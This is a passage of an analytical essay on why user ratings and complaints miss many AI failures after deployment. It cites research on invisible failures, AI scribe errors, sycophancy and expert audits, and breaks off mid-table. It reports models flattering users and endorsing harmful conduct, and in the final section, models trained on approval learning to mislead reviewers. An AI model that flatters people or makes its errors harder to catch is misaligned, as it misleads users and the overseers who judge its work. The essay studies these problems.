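# AI Failures That User Feedback Tends to Miss After Deployment

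## How feedback from deployment finds failures

In iterative deployment, a developer tests an AI model, releases it to users, watches for problems, fixes those it finds, and uses what it learned to make the next release safer. The practice depends on deployment feedback, the ratings, complaints, usage figures and conversation logs a developer gets from its users. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has explicitly adopted iterative deployment as a safety strategy, and much of the public argument about the practice concerns OpenAI's version.

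Some failures produce many of these signals within hours. Others can produce almost none for months, because users do not notice the error, are pleased by it, or are not the people it hurts. The difference lies in the path a signal must take from a harm to its correction.

### The case for learning from releases

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, gives the fullest statement of the argument. OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that can do all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person) to arrive in one sudden jump. In that case, a developer could learn little about AGI from today's systems and could only practise being careful. OpenAI gives this view as the reason it at first withheld GPT-2, its 2019 language model. The company now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. If that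 is right, the best evidence about the next system is how the current one behaves in real use, and a developer that keeps its models in the laboratory does not get that evidence.

OpenAI's earlier statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, called for a "tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration" and for society to learn while the stakes were still fairly low. Mistakes with a weak model do little harm, and people and institutions get time to adjust.

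The argument depends on early harms being small enough to correct and on the lessons applying to future systems. OpenAI acknowledges that insights from earlier models or different training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future systems. It also expects that some future models may be too risky for an ordinary release, in which case it might restrict them to trusted users or constrained settings, or release only the tools that the AI has developed.

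The current wording keeps the strategy and widens it to society as a whole. In *Our principles*, a statement published in April, OpenAI's chief executive Altman (2026) counts iterative deployment among the most important things the company has figured out, and says society has to contend with each new level of capability before the next one comes. He adds that OpenAI does not mean this as its only safety strategy, and that it may at times have to solve serious problems with governments before going further. He also expects the emergent behaviour of AI systems to become "increasingly difficult to predict". That is a good reason to watch systems in real use, since theory will not reveal what they do, but it is also a reason to doubt that last year's lessons will hold for next year's model.

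*OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reported critics' reactions to OpenAI's 2025 post. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases very often and changes little each time, and doubted that OpenAI's successive systems would differ so little. Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, objected to the burden of proof, because the post seemed to require overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone could justify a delay. Brundage did not object to iterative deployment itself, and said OpenAI had already practiced it with GPT-2 by releasing the model in stages and sharing lessons at each one.

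People still disagree, even inside OpenAI, about how large the steps will be. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that the next few years would probably bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude", in a passage that skybrian posted in *An alien mind* on the forum Tildes. OpenAI's recent documents accordingly put more weight on work done before users see anything. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from the same month, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes sandboxes during research and close monitoring of models inside the company. So nobody at OpenAI is proposing to rely on user feedback alone, but it still reaches a wider range of real situations than any other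 part of the system.

### From a harm to a correction

Suppose a chatbot tells someone that a tax return is due a month later than it really is. Before the developer can correct this, the person must notice that something went wrong, perhaps only when a penalty notice arrives. They must recognize it as a fault rather than an odd rule or their own misreading, and trace it to the chatbot, although they may have checked other sources that same week. They must then report the conversation, by now weeks old, through a channel that reaches the developer. Someone at the company, or a program, must pick the report out from all the others and identify it as an example of a failure type, a kind of failure that recurs across conversations. The developer must then find a fix that works and doesn't break something else.

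Each step before the fix loses some of the cases, and the losses compound. If one case in ten survived each of the five steps from noticing to recognition (an invented figure), only one in 100,000 would end as a report that the developer recognises. This fraction is the failure's detection probability, q. For a chatbot that returns a blank page, q is far higher because the user sees the fault at once, knows what caused it and can complain on the spot.

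The channels differ in which of these steps they require. Explicit feedback is a judgement the user deliberately gives, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and it requires all of them. A written complaint also requires all of them and takes more effort, but unlike a thumbs-down, it usually explains what went wrong. Press coverage and social media can make up for a small number of reports, since one striking screenshot may get a developer's attention faster than thousands of ratings, but they favour failures that are easy to show and strange enough to share. Implicit feedback is a judgement the developer infers from behaviour, such as the user correcting the model, rephrasing the question, or giving up and leaving. It requires the user to be dissatisfied but not to report anything.

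In an A/B test, the developer gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company gives a new model that has passed its other checks to a small number of users, then looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Because an A/B test compares averages, it can reveal a change too slight for any one user to notice, but only if the change affects something the developer measures before the test ends. A fault that both versions share does not show up in the comparison.

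Developers also use feedback in different ways. They may read reports and fix a particular fault, or they may feed the ratings into training. OpenAI describes first training a model on examples of ideal responses and then using reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can supply one of those signals. Developers can also train a preference model, which learns to predict which answers people prefer and then scores another model's answers in their place. Nobody has to read individual complaints in this kind of training, so it can work at enormous scale, but any systematic error in what users reward also goes straight into the product. This happened with the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI began to withdraw in April 2025, four days after starting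 its release.

### How sparse and noisy the signals are

Ratings are rare even among people with good reason to give them. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied professional developers at Google using a coding assistant from their own employer. It covered nine weeks of use by a random sample of 372 users who had each made more than ten requests, about 6,300 conversations and 36,000 turns in all. Every answer had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but users pressed them on only about 200 turns (0.6%) in about 120 conversations (2%), or roughly one rating for every two users. The paper attributes this to a lack of motivation to interrupt one's work, which seems right and is likely to apply in most other settings. Still, these were programmers at one company, and the rate for the general public could well be different.

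Nam and colleagues then tried to infer satisfaction from users' follow-up messages, using a language model to classify each one by sentiment. The model labelled about 7% of all turns negative and 1% positive, which gave a signal on more than 13 times as many turns as the buttons did. When two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, the model's label matched theirs in 75% of cases, and in 85% of the negative ones. Users whose messages were more negative in the first weeks were slightly less likely to come back later, though the correlation was only 0.15. The method helps find conversations that deserve a closer look, but Nam and colleagues acknowledge the main limitation that remains, which is that sentiment records how an answer seemed to the user. A user can be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with a subtly wrong one.

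Under a broader definition, implicit feedback is much more common than 8%. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) read about 110 conversations from two public collections and marked by hand every user message that contained praise, a correction, a rephrased request or a request for something missing. In longer conversations, more than half of the later user messages contained such feedback. This figure is higher than Google's mostly because the definitions differ. Liu and colleagues count a calm "could you label the y-axis?" as feedback, even though it carries no sentiment.

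This feedback is hard to extract automatically. Liu and colleagues asked a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to find it in the same conversations. Even with their improved instructions, the model found only 36% of the messages that human readers had marked, and 39% of the messages it flagged were false alarms. Praise was also an unreliable sign that a model had responded well. Some users praised the model because it had not refused an inappropriate request, and in one of the collections, many of the praised exchanges were attempts to talk the model into harmful tasks. A developer that rewarded a model for whatever users praised would also reward it for going along with some of these requests.

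Training on the feedback gave mixed results. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model revise answers in response to users' criticism, then trained small models on the revised answers. Scores rose on a benchmark of short questions. But on a harder benchmark built from real user requests, the small models did worse than ones trained on the stronger model's fresh answers to randomly chosen requests. They concluded that real user feedback is a noisy training signal.

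Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) dispute that conclusion in a newer paper, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, and the dispute affects how much a developer can automate. They took 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user had objected to an answer. They first filtered out objections that only reflected personal taste, such as wanting a vegan recipe. A model then revised each answer twice, once with the user's objection and once without it. Including the objection raised the share of revisions that fixed the problem from 70% to 89% for a larger model and from 26% to 53% for a small one.

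Don-Yehiya and colleagues then took the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a strong model to judge which of the two answers was better. It chose the fixed answer in only 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the small one. The judge could also declare a tie, which counted as a miss. The researchers suggest that models tend to misjudge problems they cannot fix without help, and that the judge gives too much credit to style. If so, earlier work found feedback unhelpful partly because an automatic judge scored the results.

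I would put less weight on the size of the improvement than on its direction.

The real-conversation test counted a revision as fixed if it addressed the user's objection, which favours a model that was given the objection. Human checks also agreed only weakly with the test's automatic scoring (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In the same comparison on 2,000 answers with planted errors, human checks agreed well with the scoring (0.81), and feedback again helped, raising the fix rate from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78% for the small one. Users seem to have information about an answer that a model reviewing it lacks. A developer cannot safely replace user reports with automatic review, and may discard a good correction because its automatic judge scores the uncorrected answer higher.

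### The arithmetic of detection

Given signals this sparse, it may seem surprising that the process finds anything. The explanation is scale. If each instance of a failure leads to a recognisable report with probability q, then it goes unreported with probability 1 − q. If the instances are independent, all n of them go unreported with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance of at least one report is therefore

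1 − (1 − q)^n.

Take the q of one in 100,000 from the tax example:

| Instances (n) | Expected reports | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

A failure that happens a million times is almost certain to be detected, even though only one in 100,000 people affected produces a usable report. Iterative deployment is strong for this reason, because a product with hundreds of millions of users needs only a few attentive ones. If q is the chance that an instance leads to a usable report, a 95% chance of detection takes roughly 3/q instances, here 300,000. A failure that happens a million times a day reaches that number in about seven hours, while one that happens a thousand times a day takes most of a year. Feedback therefore finds common, noticeable failures quickly but finds rarer ones late, after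 they have affected many more people than reported them.

However, one report is not much use if nobody can tell it from the rest. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 10 million conversations and 10,000 of them contain a certain failure. If one user in five notices, 2,000 do, and if 2% of those leave a rating, the failure gets 40 ratings. If users rate 2% of all conversations, those 40 are among 200,000. The formula, applied to ratings alone, gives near certainty that somebody has rated an instance, but a reviewer who reads 1,000 of the ratings at random has only an 18% chance of seeing any of the 40. The total number of thumbs-down would not reveal the failure either. If a quarter of all ratings are negative, chance alone typically moves that total by about 190 in either direction, so 40 more would not stand out.

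In this example, the failure is harder to find in the ratings than in the conversations. It appears in one conversation in 1,000 but only one rating in 5,000, because four-fifths of the affected users never noticed it. Real users who notice a failure are probably more likely than others to leave a rating, which would make the failure somewhat more common in the ratings. Sorting the ratings by subject helps more. If all 40 ratings concern tax deadlines, and users left only 400 ratings on that subject, then a tenth of them report the same fault and a reviewer will probably see it. But the developer has to think of sorting by the right subject, which is easier when it already suspects the fault. So q has to include both the chance that the user sends the report and the chance that the developer recognises it.

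Even when it accounts for recognition, the formula fails in five cases. When a wrong answer looks just like a right one, q is close to zero, and even a large number of instances is unlikely to produce a report. If q is one in a billion, a million instances give a 0.1% chance of a single report. When users enjoy the failure, they rate it positively, so more instances strengthen the apparent case for keeping it. When harm builds up over months of use, the person harmed may see it clearly but still be unable to trace it to its cause. A job applicant wrongly rejected by an employer's AI has no way to report the error, because the thumbs-down button is on the employer's screen. And for some failures, the first instance does so much harm that even a report certain to arrive would come too late.

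## Errors that users do not notice

A developer hears about a wrong answer only if somebody realises it was wrong. Some markets have a similar problem. Buyers can judge some goods before they pay and others after using them, but in 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni pointed out that buyers cannot judge the quality of certain goods even after using them. One of their examples was an operation to remove an appendix. A month later, the patient feels much the same whether the appendix was diseased or healthy. Economists call such goods credence goods because the buyer has to take the seller's word for their quality.

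A chatbot's answers can be any of these kinds. If a chatbot writes code that crashes, the programmer sees an error message within seconds and pastes it back into the conversation. Suppose instead that a tenant asks it to summarise a lease, and the summary omits an exception that lets the landlord end the tenancy early. The summary reads well and the tenant signs. The landlord may never use the exception, and then nobody learns of the mistake. If the landlord does use it two years later, the tenant will probably blame the landlord or the lease. Code can also be a credence good, for example when it runs without errors but has a security hole.

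### Why a wrong answer leaves no trace

People mostly ask about things they do not already know. In interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), most participants said they could generally tell when ChatGPT was wrong, especially if they knew the subject. One noticed mistakes on topics they had already been researching. Another judged by whether the answer had "a weird way to say it". But participants could only describe errors they had caught, and odd phrasing becomes a less useful cue as models write better.

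Users who could judge an answer may still not check it, because checking can take more work than asking did. Verifying a summary of a 60-page contract, for example, means reading all 60 pages. Even professionals face this problem with short texts. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians on an online portal where AI drafts the physicians' replies. Correcting a draft can take a physician longer than writing the reply from scratch, according to *ai drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time*, a news item on the same study. Unlike private users, physicians have a duty to make the correction anyway. People also defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*,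 a review of AI in medical education.

Omissions can be harder to notice than false statements because they leave nothing on the page for the reader to doubt. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, gives this as a reason why doctors may find omissions especially hard to spot. The evidence on people is mixed, though. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite an experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other objective errors.

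AI reviewers miss omissions much more often than they miss added or altered facts. Fox and colleagues made pairs of clinical notes that differed by a single error, then asked an AI judge with access to the transcript to score both. When the error was an addition or alteration, the judge scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on the setup. When the error was a missing fact, it did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Like the judge, the tenant has the source to check against, but would have to read the whole lease to find the exception missing from the summary.

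The wording of a wrong answer may also give users no reason to doubt it. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested this on the small language model that Apple lets app developers use on its devices. They collected 3,019 short answers for which the model had stated a confidence of at least 80 out of 100, and 2,161 of them were wrong. They then trained a classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones using only 15 features that a user could see, including length, readability, hedging and the stated confidence. It scored 0.55 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The stated confidence did not help because it was nearly always about 99%.

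Unlike a classifier, a person who knows the answer can spot an error without surface cues. The model is also very small by current standards (about 3 billion parameters), so its error rate does not apply to the main chatbots. Pandey and colleagues say its errors are less detectable than those of three comparable models, but by their own figures, the errors of one of the three, Google's Gemma, are slightly less detectable still.

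They also found a partial remedy that does not rely on users. If a developer asks the model the same question several times and withholds the answer when the attempts disagree, confident fabrications fall from 75% to 3%, and the accuracy of the remaining answers rises from 43% to 83%. This method takes more computation, leaves more questions unanswered, and misses errors that the model makes the same way every time.

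### How many failures pass without a complaint

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to measure how often users did not object to a failure. They used WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants got free ChatGPT access in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations without identifying details.

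For the first version of the paper, Potts and Sudhof had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read about 169,000 English conversations and attach any of 28 tags, such as a factual error or a correction by the user, citing the passage that justified each tag. They tuned the process on 60 conversations they had reviewed by hand, then each read 100 more to check the tags. Claude tagged 29,640 conversations (18%) as having failed the user's goal. In 6,582 of those, the user had also reacted openly, for instance by complaining or correcting the AI. The other 78% were invisible failures, in which the user gave no sign of a problem during the conversation.

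The revised version uses 100,000 conversations and a more elaborate procedure, in which three models propose tags and one of them then makes the final decision. It puts the invisible share at 79%. Both versions sort the invisible failures into eight patterns, which Potts and Sudhof call archetypes:

| Archetype | What happens |
|---|---|
| Confidence trap | The AI states something false with certainty and the user accepts it |
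| Silent mismatch | The AI gives a plausible answer to a question the user did not mean |
| Drift | The conversation moves away from the user's goal |
| Death spiral | The AI keeps giving much the same answer without progress |
| Contradiction unravel | The AI reverses an earlier statement without acknowledging it |
| Walkaway | The user stops replying with the goal unmet |
| Partial recovery | The conversation gets back on course, but the user gets only part of what they wanted |
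| Mystery failure | The goal goes unmet and none of the other patterns explains why |

The total hardly changed between versions, but the proportions of the archetypes shifted. In the first version, drift was the most common archetype and walkaways made up only about 6% of failures. In the revised version, walkaways are the most common. The sizes of the individual categories therefore seem to depend a good deal on who labels the failures.

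The walkaways also show that users can notice an "invisible" failure, since someone can read a useless answer, recognize it as useless and close the window without replying. In the first version's sample, almost two-thirds of conversations had only one user message, and those users could not have shown a reaction without writing another. Among conversations with more than one user message, the invisible share was 55% in the first version and 50% in the revised one. The 50% figure is the better measure of how often people who are still engaged let a failure pass. A developer that reads only the text of conversations misses both these people and those who leave, though usage figures might help it detect those who leave.

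There are other reasons to treat the numbers as rough. A language model labelled both whether an answer had failed and whether the user had reacted, and for specialised questions nobody checked its labels against an answer key. Potts and Sudhof note that a thorough human review of one conversation can take extensive research. They also labelled old ChatGPT answers with much stronger models, an advantage that a developer monitoring its newest model does not have. Potts and Sudhof both work at Bigspin AI, a company whose business is analysing AI conversations, and Potts is also at Stanford.

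The age of the ChatGPT models also matters because better models might not make these mistakes. In the first version of their paper, Potts and Sudhof had a stronger model review 1,044 of the failures. It attributed 91% of them at least partly to how the model and user interacted, for example when the model guessed at an ambiguous request instead of asking. They estimated that 94% of those would persist with a more capable model. In the revised version, they tested this more directly by having four newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4) answer 2,000 of the original user prompts and labelling the results in the same way. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10% for the newer models.

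That is hard to reconcile with the 94% estimate, because more than three-quarters of the failures disappeared. Potts and Sudhof stress that the great majority of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this was almost inevitable because no user read the new answers and could object to them. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, also assigned the final labels and may have overlooked mistakes that it would make itself.

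The test is more informative about which problems remain. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, drifting off topic disappeared. Answering without asking for a needed clarification fell only from 39.5% of conversations to 21.7%, and giving more than the user asked for rose from 17.2% to 27.9%. Potts and Sudhof calculate that even if ChatGPT failed in only 1% of its messages, it would have had 26 million failures a day at its mid-2025 level of use.

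### Skilled users

In a follow-up study, *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) asked whether people skilled at using AI catch more of its failures. They sampled 1,000 WildChat conversations a month from May 2023 to July 2025 and had a language model rate each user's skill. Removing two large batches of unusual traffic left about 21,000 conversations. The least skilled users had failures in 24% of their conversations, and 85.6% of those failures were invisible. The most skilled users had failures in 64% of theirs, but only 22.1% of those failures were invisible. Skilled users brought harder tasks and argued with the answers.

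Part of this result is true by definition. The model rated users' skill from the same conversations and counted refining and questioning answers as signs of skill, so users who reacted to failures were more likely to get a high rating.

The percentages also slightly understate how much skilled users miss. Potts and Sudhof class some failures as mixed, meaning that the user caught one problem and missed another. Counting these, about 41% of the skilled users' failures were at least partly invisible, compared with about 88% for the least skilled. Given each group's failure rate, skilled users missed something in about 26% of their conversations and the least skilled in about 21%. Skill seems to produce many more complaints for a developer to learn from, but skilled users still miss some problems.

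### Tests scored against the truth

Conversation logs can't show whether a user who said nothing noticed an error, but experiments can test this because the researchers know which answers are false. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 US adults 18 questions each, on subjects such as health, law and finance. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written a true and a deliberately false answer to every question. Each participant saw equal numbers of true and false answers, and most also saw a few refusals.

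On a five-point scale of accuracy, participants rated false answers about 0.8 points lower than true ones. The average over both was 3.5, which implies about 3.9 for true answers and 3.1 for false ones, so the average false answer still scored slightly above the middle of the scale. The gap was smaller (0.7) among participants who strongly disliked uncertainty.

The experiment could overstate or understate how often people miss errors in ordinary use. Repeatedly asking people to rate accuracy puts them on guard, which would make them better at spotting errors than someone who just wants an answer. But the questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, so the false answers may have been unusually believable. Participants also rated their satisfaction, and every group that saw refusals was more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. Unexplained refusals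 scored only about 1.2 out of 5. A developer relying on these scores would conclude that the refusals were the problem.

Experts do better in some settings but badly in others. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced. Despite having the image in front of them and years of training, most of the radiologists followed the bad advice more often than not. An error rate of 12 in 40 is probably far higher than a hospital would accept in a real product, and radiologists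 who had used such a product for months might have learned to distrust it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a similar pattern in a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, whose accuracy fell below their unaided level when the AI was wrong.

Fabrications that contradict the record seem easier to catch. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI-drafted discharge notes that found six omissions and one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Of the six physicians who worked from that draft, five removed the fabrication, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. The omissions were probably minor, because the physicians left out the same items 58% of the time when they wrote notes by hand. A single fabrication is weak evidence, but *For the record* cites a finding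 that human review of notes produced by speech recognition cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

One plausible explanation is that physicians can check a note against a chart or a recording, while radiologists reading a mammogram have no such reference. Most people who ask a chatbot for advice also have little to check the answer against, and they lack the training that radiologists have.

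### One expert among many users

The main counterargument is that a failure can be invisible in nearly every conversation and still come to light. A developer can learn of a wrong answer that the tenant missed if one housing lawyer asks the same question, gets the same answer and complains. If the failure happens often, a tiny share of experts is enough to reveal it. Evidence from WildChat supports this, since highly skilled users were rare but complained far more. Potts and Sudhof also found that visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where many users are experts and can run the code to see if it works.

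The reply is convincing for errors that recur in the same form. If a chatbot keeps giving the wrong filing deadline, or inventing a function that a popular programming library does not have, a user who knows better will sooner or later see the error. That user's correction then helps everyone, provided the developer believes one expert over thousands of satisfied users. An automatic reviewer may not help the developer decide, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that an AI judge often failed to prefer the corrected answer.

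It is much weaker for errors specific to one person's documents or circumstances, because the housing lawyer never sees the tenant's lease. The errors may well share a general type, such as dropping exceptions from long contracts, but each one involves a different clause in a different document.

Suppose a chatbot summarises a million contracts and omits an important exception from 10,000 of them (these numbers are invented). If one user in 100 is a lawyer who checks the summary against the contract, and 2% of those who find a mistake report it, the developer can expect two reports. One might concern a break clause in a lease and the other a water-damage exclusion in an insurance policy, so whoever reads them will probably treat them as unrelated mistakes. Two reports of the same wrong filing deadline would be easier to trace to one fault. Lawyers may also write more careful requests than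 other users, and so trigger the failure less often.

An eight-week record of one AI agent system has evidence for both sides. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs, such as summarising notes and research papers, and sent the results to its owner through messaging apps. Between April and June 2026 Wu documented 22 incidents in which something had gone wrong while every automatic indicator showed normal operation. They lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. The system had more than 4,000 software tests and over 800 other checks, but about 70% of the silent failures came to light because a person read the output and thought something was off. (The tests scored close to zero partly by construction, since Wu left out any failure they had caught.)

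In one incident, a fault filled a data store with error messages. The language model that was supposed to find themes in the owner's notes turned those messages into a confident analysis of a nonexistent "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system delivered the analysis as a routine digest.

A single attentive reader can outperform thousands of automatic checks, but the reader in this case was also the system's owner and engineer, and set aside half an hour a week to look at its output as a user would. In one incident, the assistant announced the public release of a software version that existed only in the project's internal change log. Hardly anyone but the owner could have known that this was false. Even the owner missed some errors. When the AI step of a weekly review failed, a backup program filled the review with leftover headings, and the result looked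 plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

Wu acknowledges that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive operator, and no independent reviewer classified the incidents. The millions of customers a large company serves each know their own affairs as well as Wu did, but few will read the output as carefully, and fewer still can trace an odd paragraph to its cause.

### What expert audits recover

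A developer can have experts check a random sample of outputs instead of relying on users to notice, understand and report errors. The experts need the source material as well as the output, so a lawyer checking a summary of a lease would also get the lease.

Medicine has gone furthest in studying unnoticed errors, because hospitals adopted AI scribes quickly and a wrong note can hurt a patient. In the two-month pilot reported in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of them (4.7%) for omissions, wrongly included material, fabrications and bias. Omissions were the most common concern, in 18% of the assessed notes. The physicians were checking notes of their own consultations, so they relied partly on memory. Surveys have the same limitation, and respondents cannot report errors they overlooked.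 In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44% of British general practitioners who used such tools said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked notes against transcripts instead of memory in *One note in three*. They ran 142 consultations, some recorded and some scripted, through three commercial scribes, producing 565 notes. An AI model searched the notes for possible errors. Two AI reviewers with the full transcript then tried to refute each important candidate, and a third broke ties. At least one error survived this review in 31.3% of the notes. Many of these errors concerned allergies and medication. Two of the three products recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations, including one in which the clinician says aloud that an examination would normally happen at this point but is impossible. A physician on the team upheld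 20 of 21 sampled errors, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12.

The measured error rate depends heavily on how strict the reviewers are. Fox and colleagues had the same model review 1,295 of the candidates under two sets of instructions. It confirmed 9.3% under the strict instructions and 79.0% under the lenient ones. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. The two clinicians also checked some candidates that the strict reviewers had rejected, and judged every one to be a genuine failure. An audit is therefore useful for showing what kinds of error a product makes and for comparing two versions under the same rules, but its error rate means little without the reviewers' instructions.

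Developers would like AI reviewers to do this work because experts are expensive, but AI reviewers are not yet good at finding missing information. Fox and colleagues got the best results by having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete ones. A cheaper version flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively. Both versions missed most of the notes with omissions, even though the reviewer had a full transcript to check them against.

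Audits and user feedback find different failures. An expert who reads 300 answers has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a failure that affects one answer in 100, even if no user would notice it. At 15 minutes an answer, that takes 75 hours. For a failure that affects one answer in 10,000, the expert would have to read 30,000 answers to have the same chance, which would take 7,500 hours. Users generate that many answers quickly, so feedback is better for finding rare failures, as long as some users can notice them. A developer can find more failures with the same amount of reading by sampling from areas where it expects trouble, such as contract summaries, but only if it already suspects the problem.

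An auditor also sees only what the user typed. If a self-employed person asks about a tax deadline without mentioning their work, and the chatbot gives the date for employees, the auditor may find nothing wrong with the conversation. To find such cases, the developer would have to contact a sample of users some weeks later and ask what happened when they acted on the answer.

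## Failures that users rate highly

Some failures please users, who then rate them highly. A thumbs-up records only how an answer seemed to one person when they read it. Suppose someone has quarrelled with a sister about their father's care and asks a chatbot who was right. The chatbot has heard only one side, but it replies that the user set a healthy boundary and owes nobody an apology. The user feels better, presses thumbs-up and does not ring the sister. If the two then stop speaking for a year, the rating doesn't change. False reassurance gets high ratings for the same reason, because someone who reads that a changing mole is probably harmless feels relieved at once.

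Collecting more ratings does not help, because averaging over many users partly cancels out careless ratings but not a preference that most users share. Suppose that 80% of ratings are positive for one version of a chatbot and 82% for a second version that flatters more. With 500 ratings for each version, the difference could easily be chance. With 50,000 each, it is about eight times the standard error, and the developer would confidently choose the second version even though it is worse.

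### How flattery affects advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) measured how often models flatter people who ask for advice and how the flattery affects them. Most earlier tests of sycophancy checked whether a model agreed with a false statement. Cheng and colleagues tested more broadly whether the model endorses what the user has done. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they did what was right for them, the model flatters the user even though it contradicts them.

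On about 3,000 general requests for advice, 11 models endorsed the user's conduct 48% more often than human advisers, who endorsed it in 39% of cases. When statements described harmful conduct, such as faking a former supervisor's signature, the models endorsed it 47% of the time. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

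The first two rates count only answers that explicitly took a side, which for the median model meant 885 of the 3,027 advice requests. The pattern held under different ways of counting the other answers. On the Reddit posts, the models had to choose between two verdicts, so a model that guessed at random would also have sided with about half the posters.

The three experiments on people are more informative. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the Reddit forum, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. On a seven-point scale, people who got the flattering replies rated themselves 2.0 and 1.5 points more in the right in the imagined disputes, and 1.0 point more in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends,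 by 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 points in the same order. When participants wrote a message to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

Participants still rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more and said they were more likely to use it again. They did not seem to recognise the flattery. In an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one.

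The main weakness is the comparison. In the live conversations, the researchers instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". It is not very surprising that people preferred flattery to condemnation, and they might have liked a tactful, balanced answer just as much. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because participants often took neutral replies as endorsement. Nobody knew who had been at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel vindicated. The main measures were intentions stated minutes after the conversation, rather than what people later did. Still, in all three experiments the replies that made people less willing to make amends also got higher ratings, and a developer comparing two models would have seen only the ratings.

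### Training on approval

Training a model on ratings changes which errors it makes, so the harm is greater than if developers used ratings only to choose between finished models. Errors that raters catch lower the score, so training makes them rarer, but errors that raters miss carry no penalty. Anything that makes an error harder to catch, such as a more confident argument or a plausible statistic, raises the score and becomes more common. Complaints can then fall while the number of errors stays the same. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has argued in general terms that fixing the problems people can see leaves the ones they can't.

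Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training on people's approval. The researchers trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to solve programming problems, both tasks with known answers. For the questions, the reward came from preference models, one built from general chatbot ratings and one from people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, the reward came from passing the two simplest tests, because reviewers in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. Paid reviewers then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

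After training, reviewers approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output, but the output was hardly more correct. The table shows what happened to the wrong answers.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved, before training | Wrong answers approved, after training | Caught per 100 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% | 53, then 30 |
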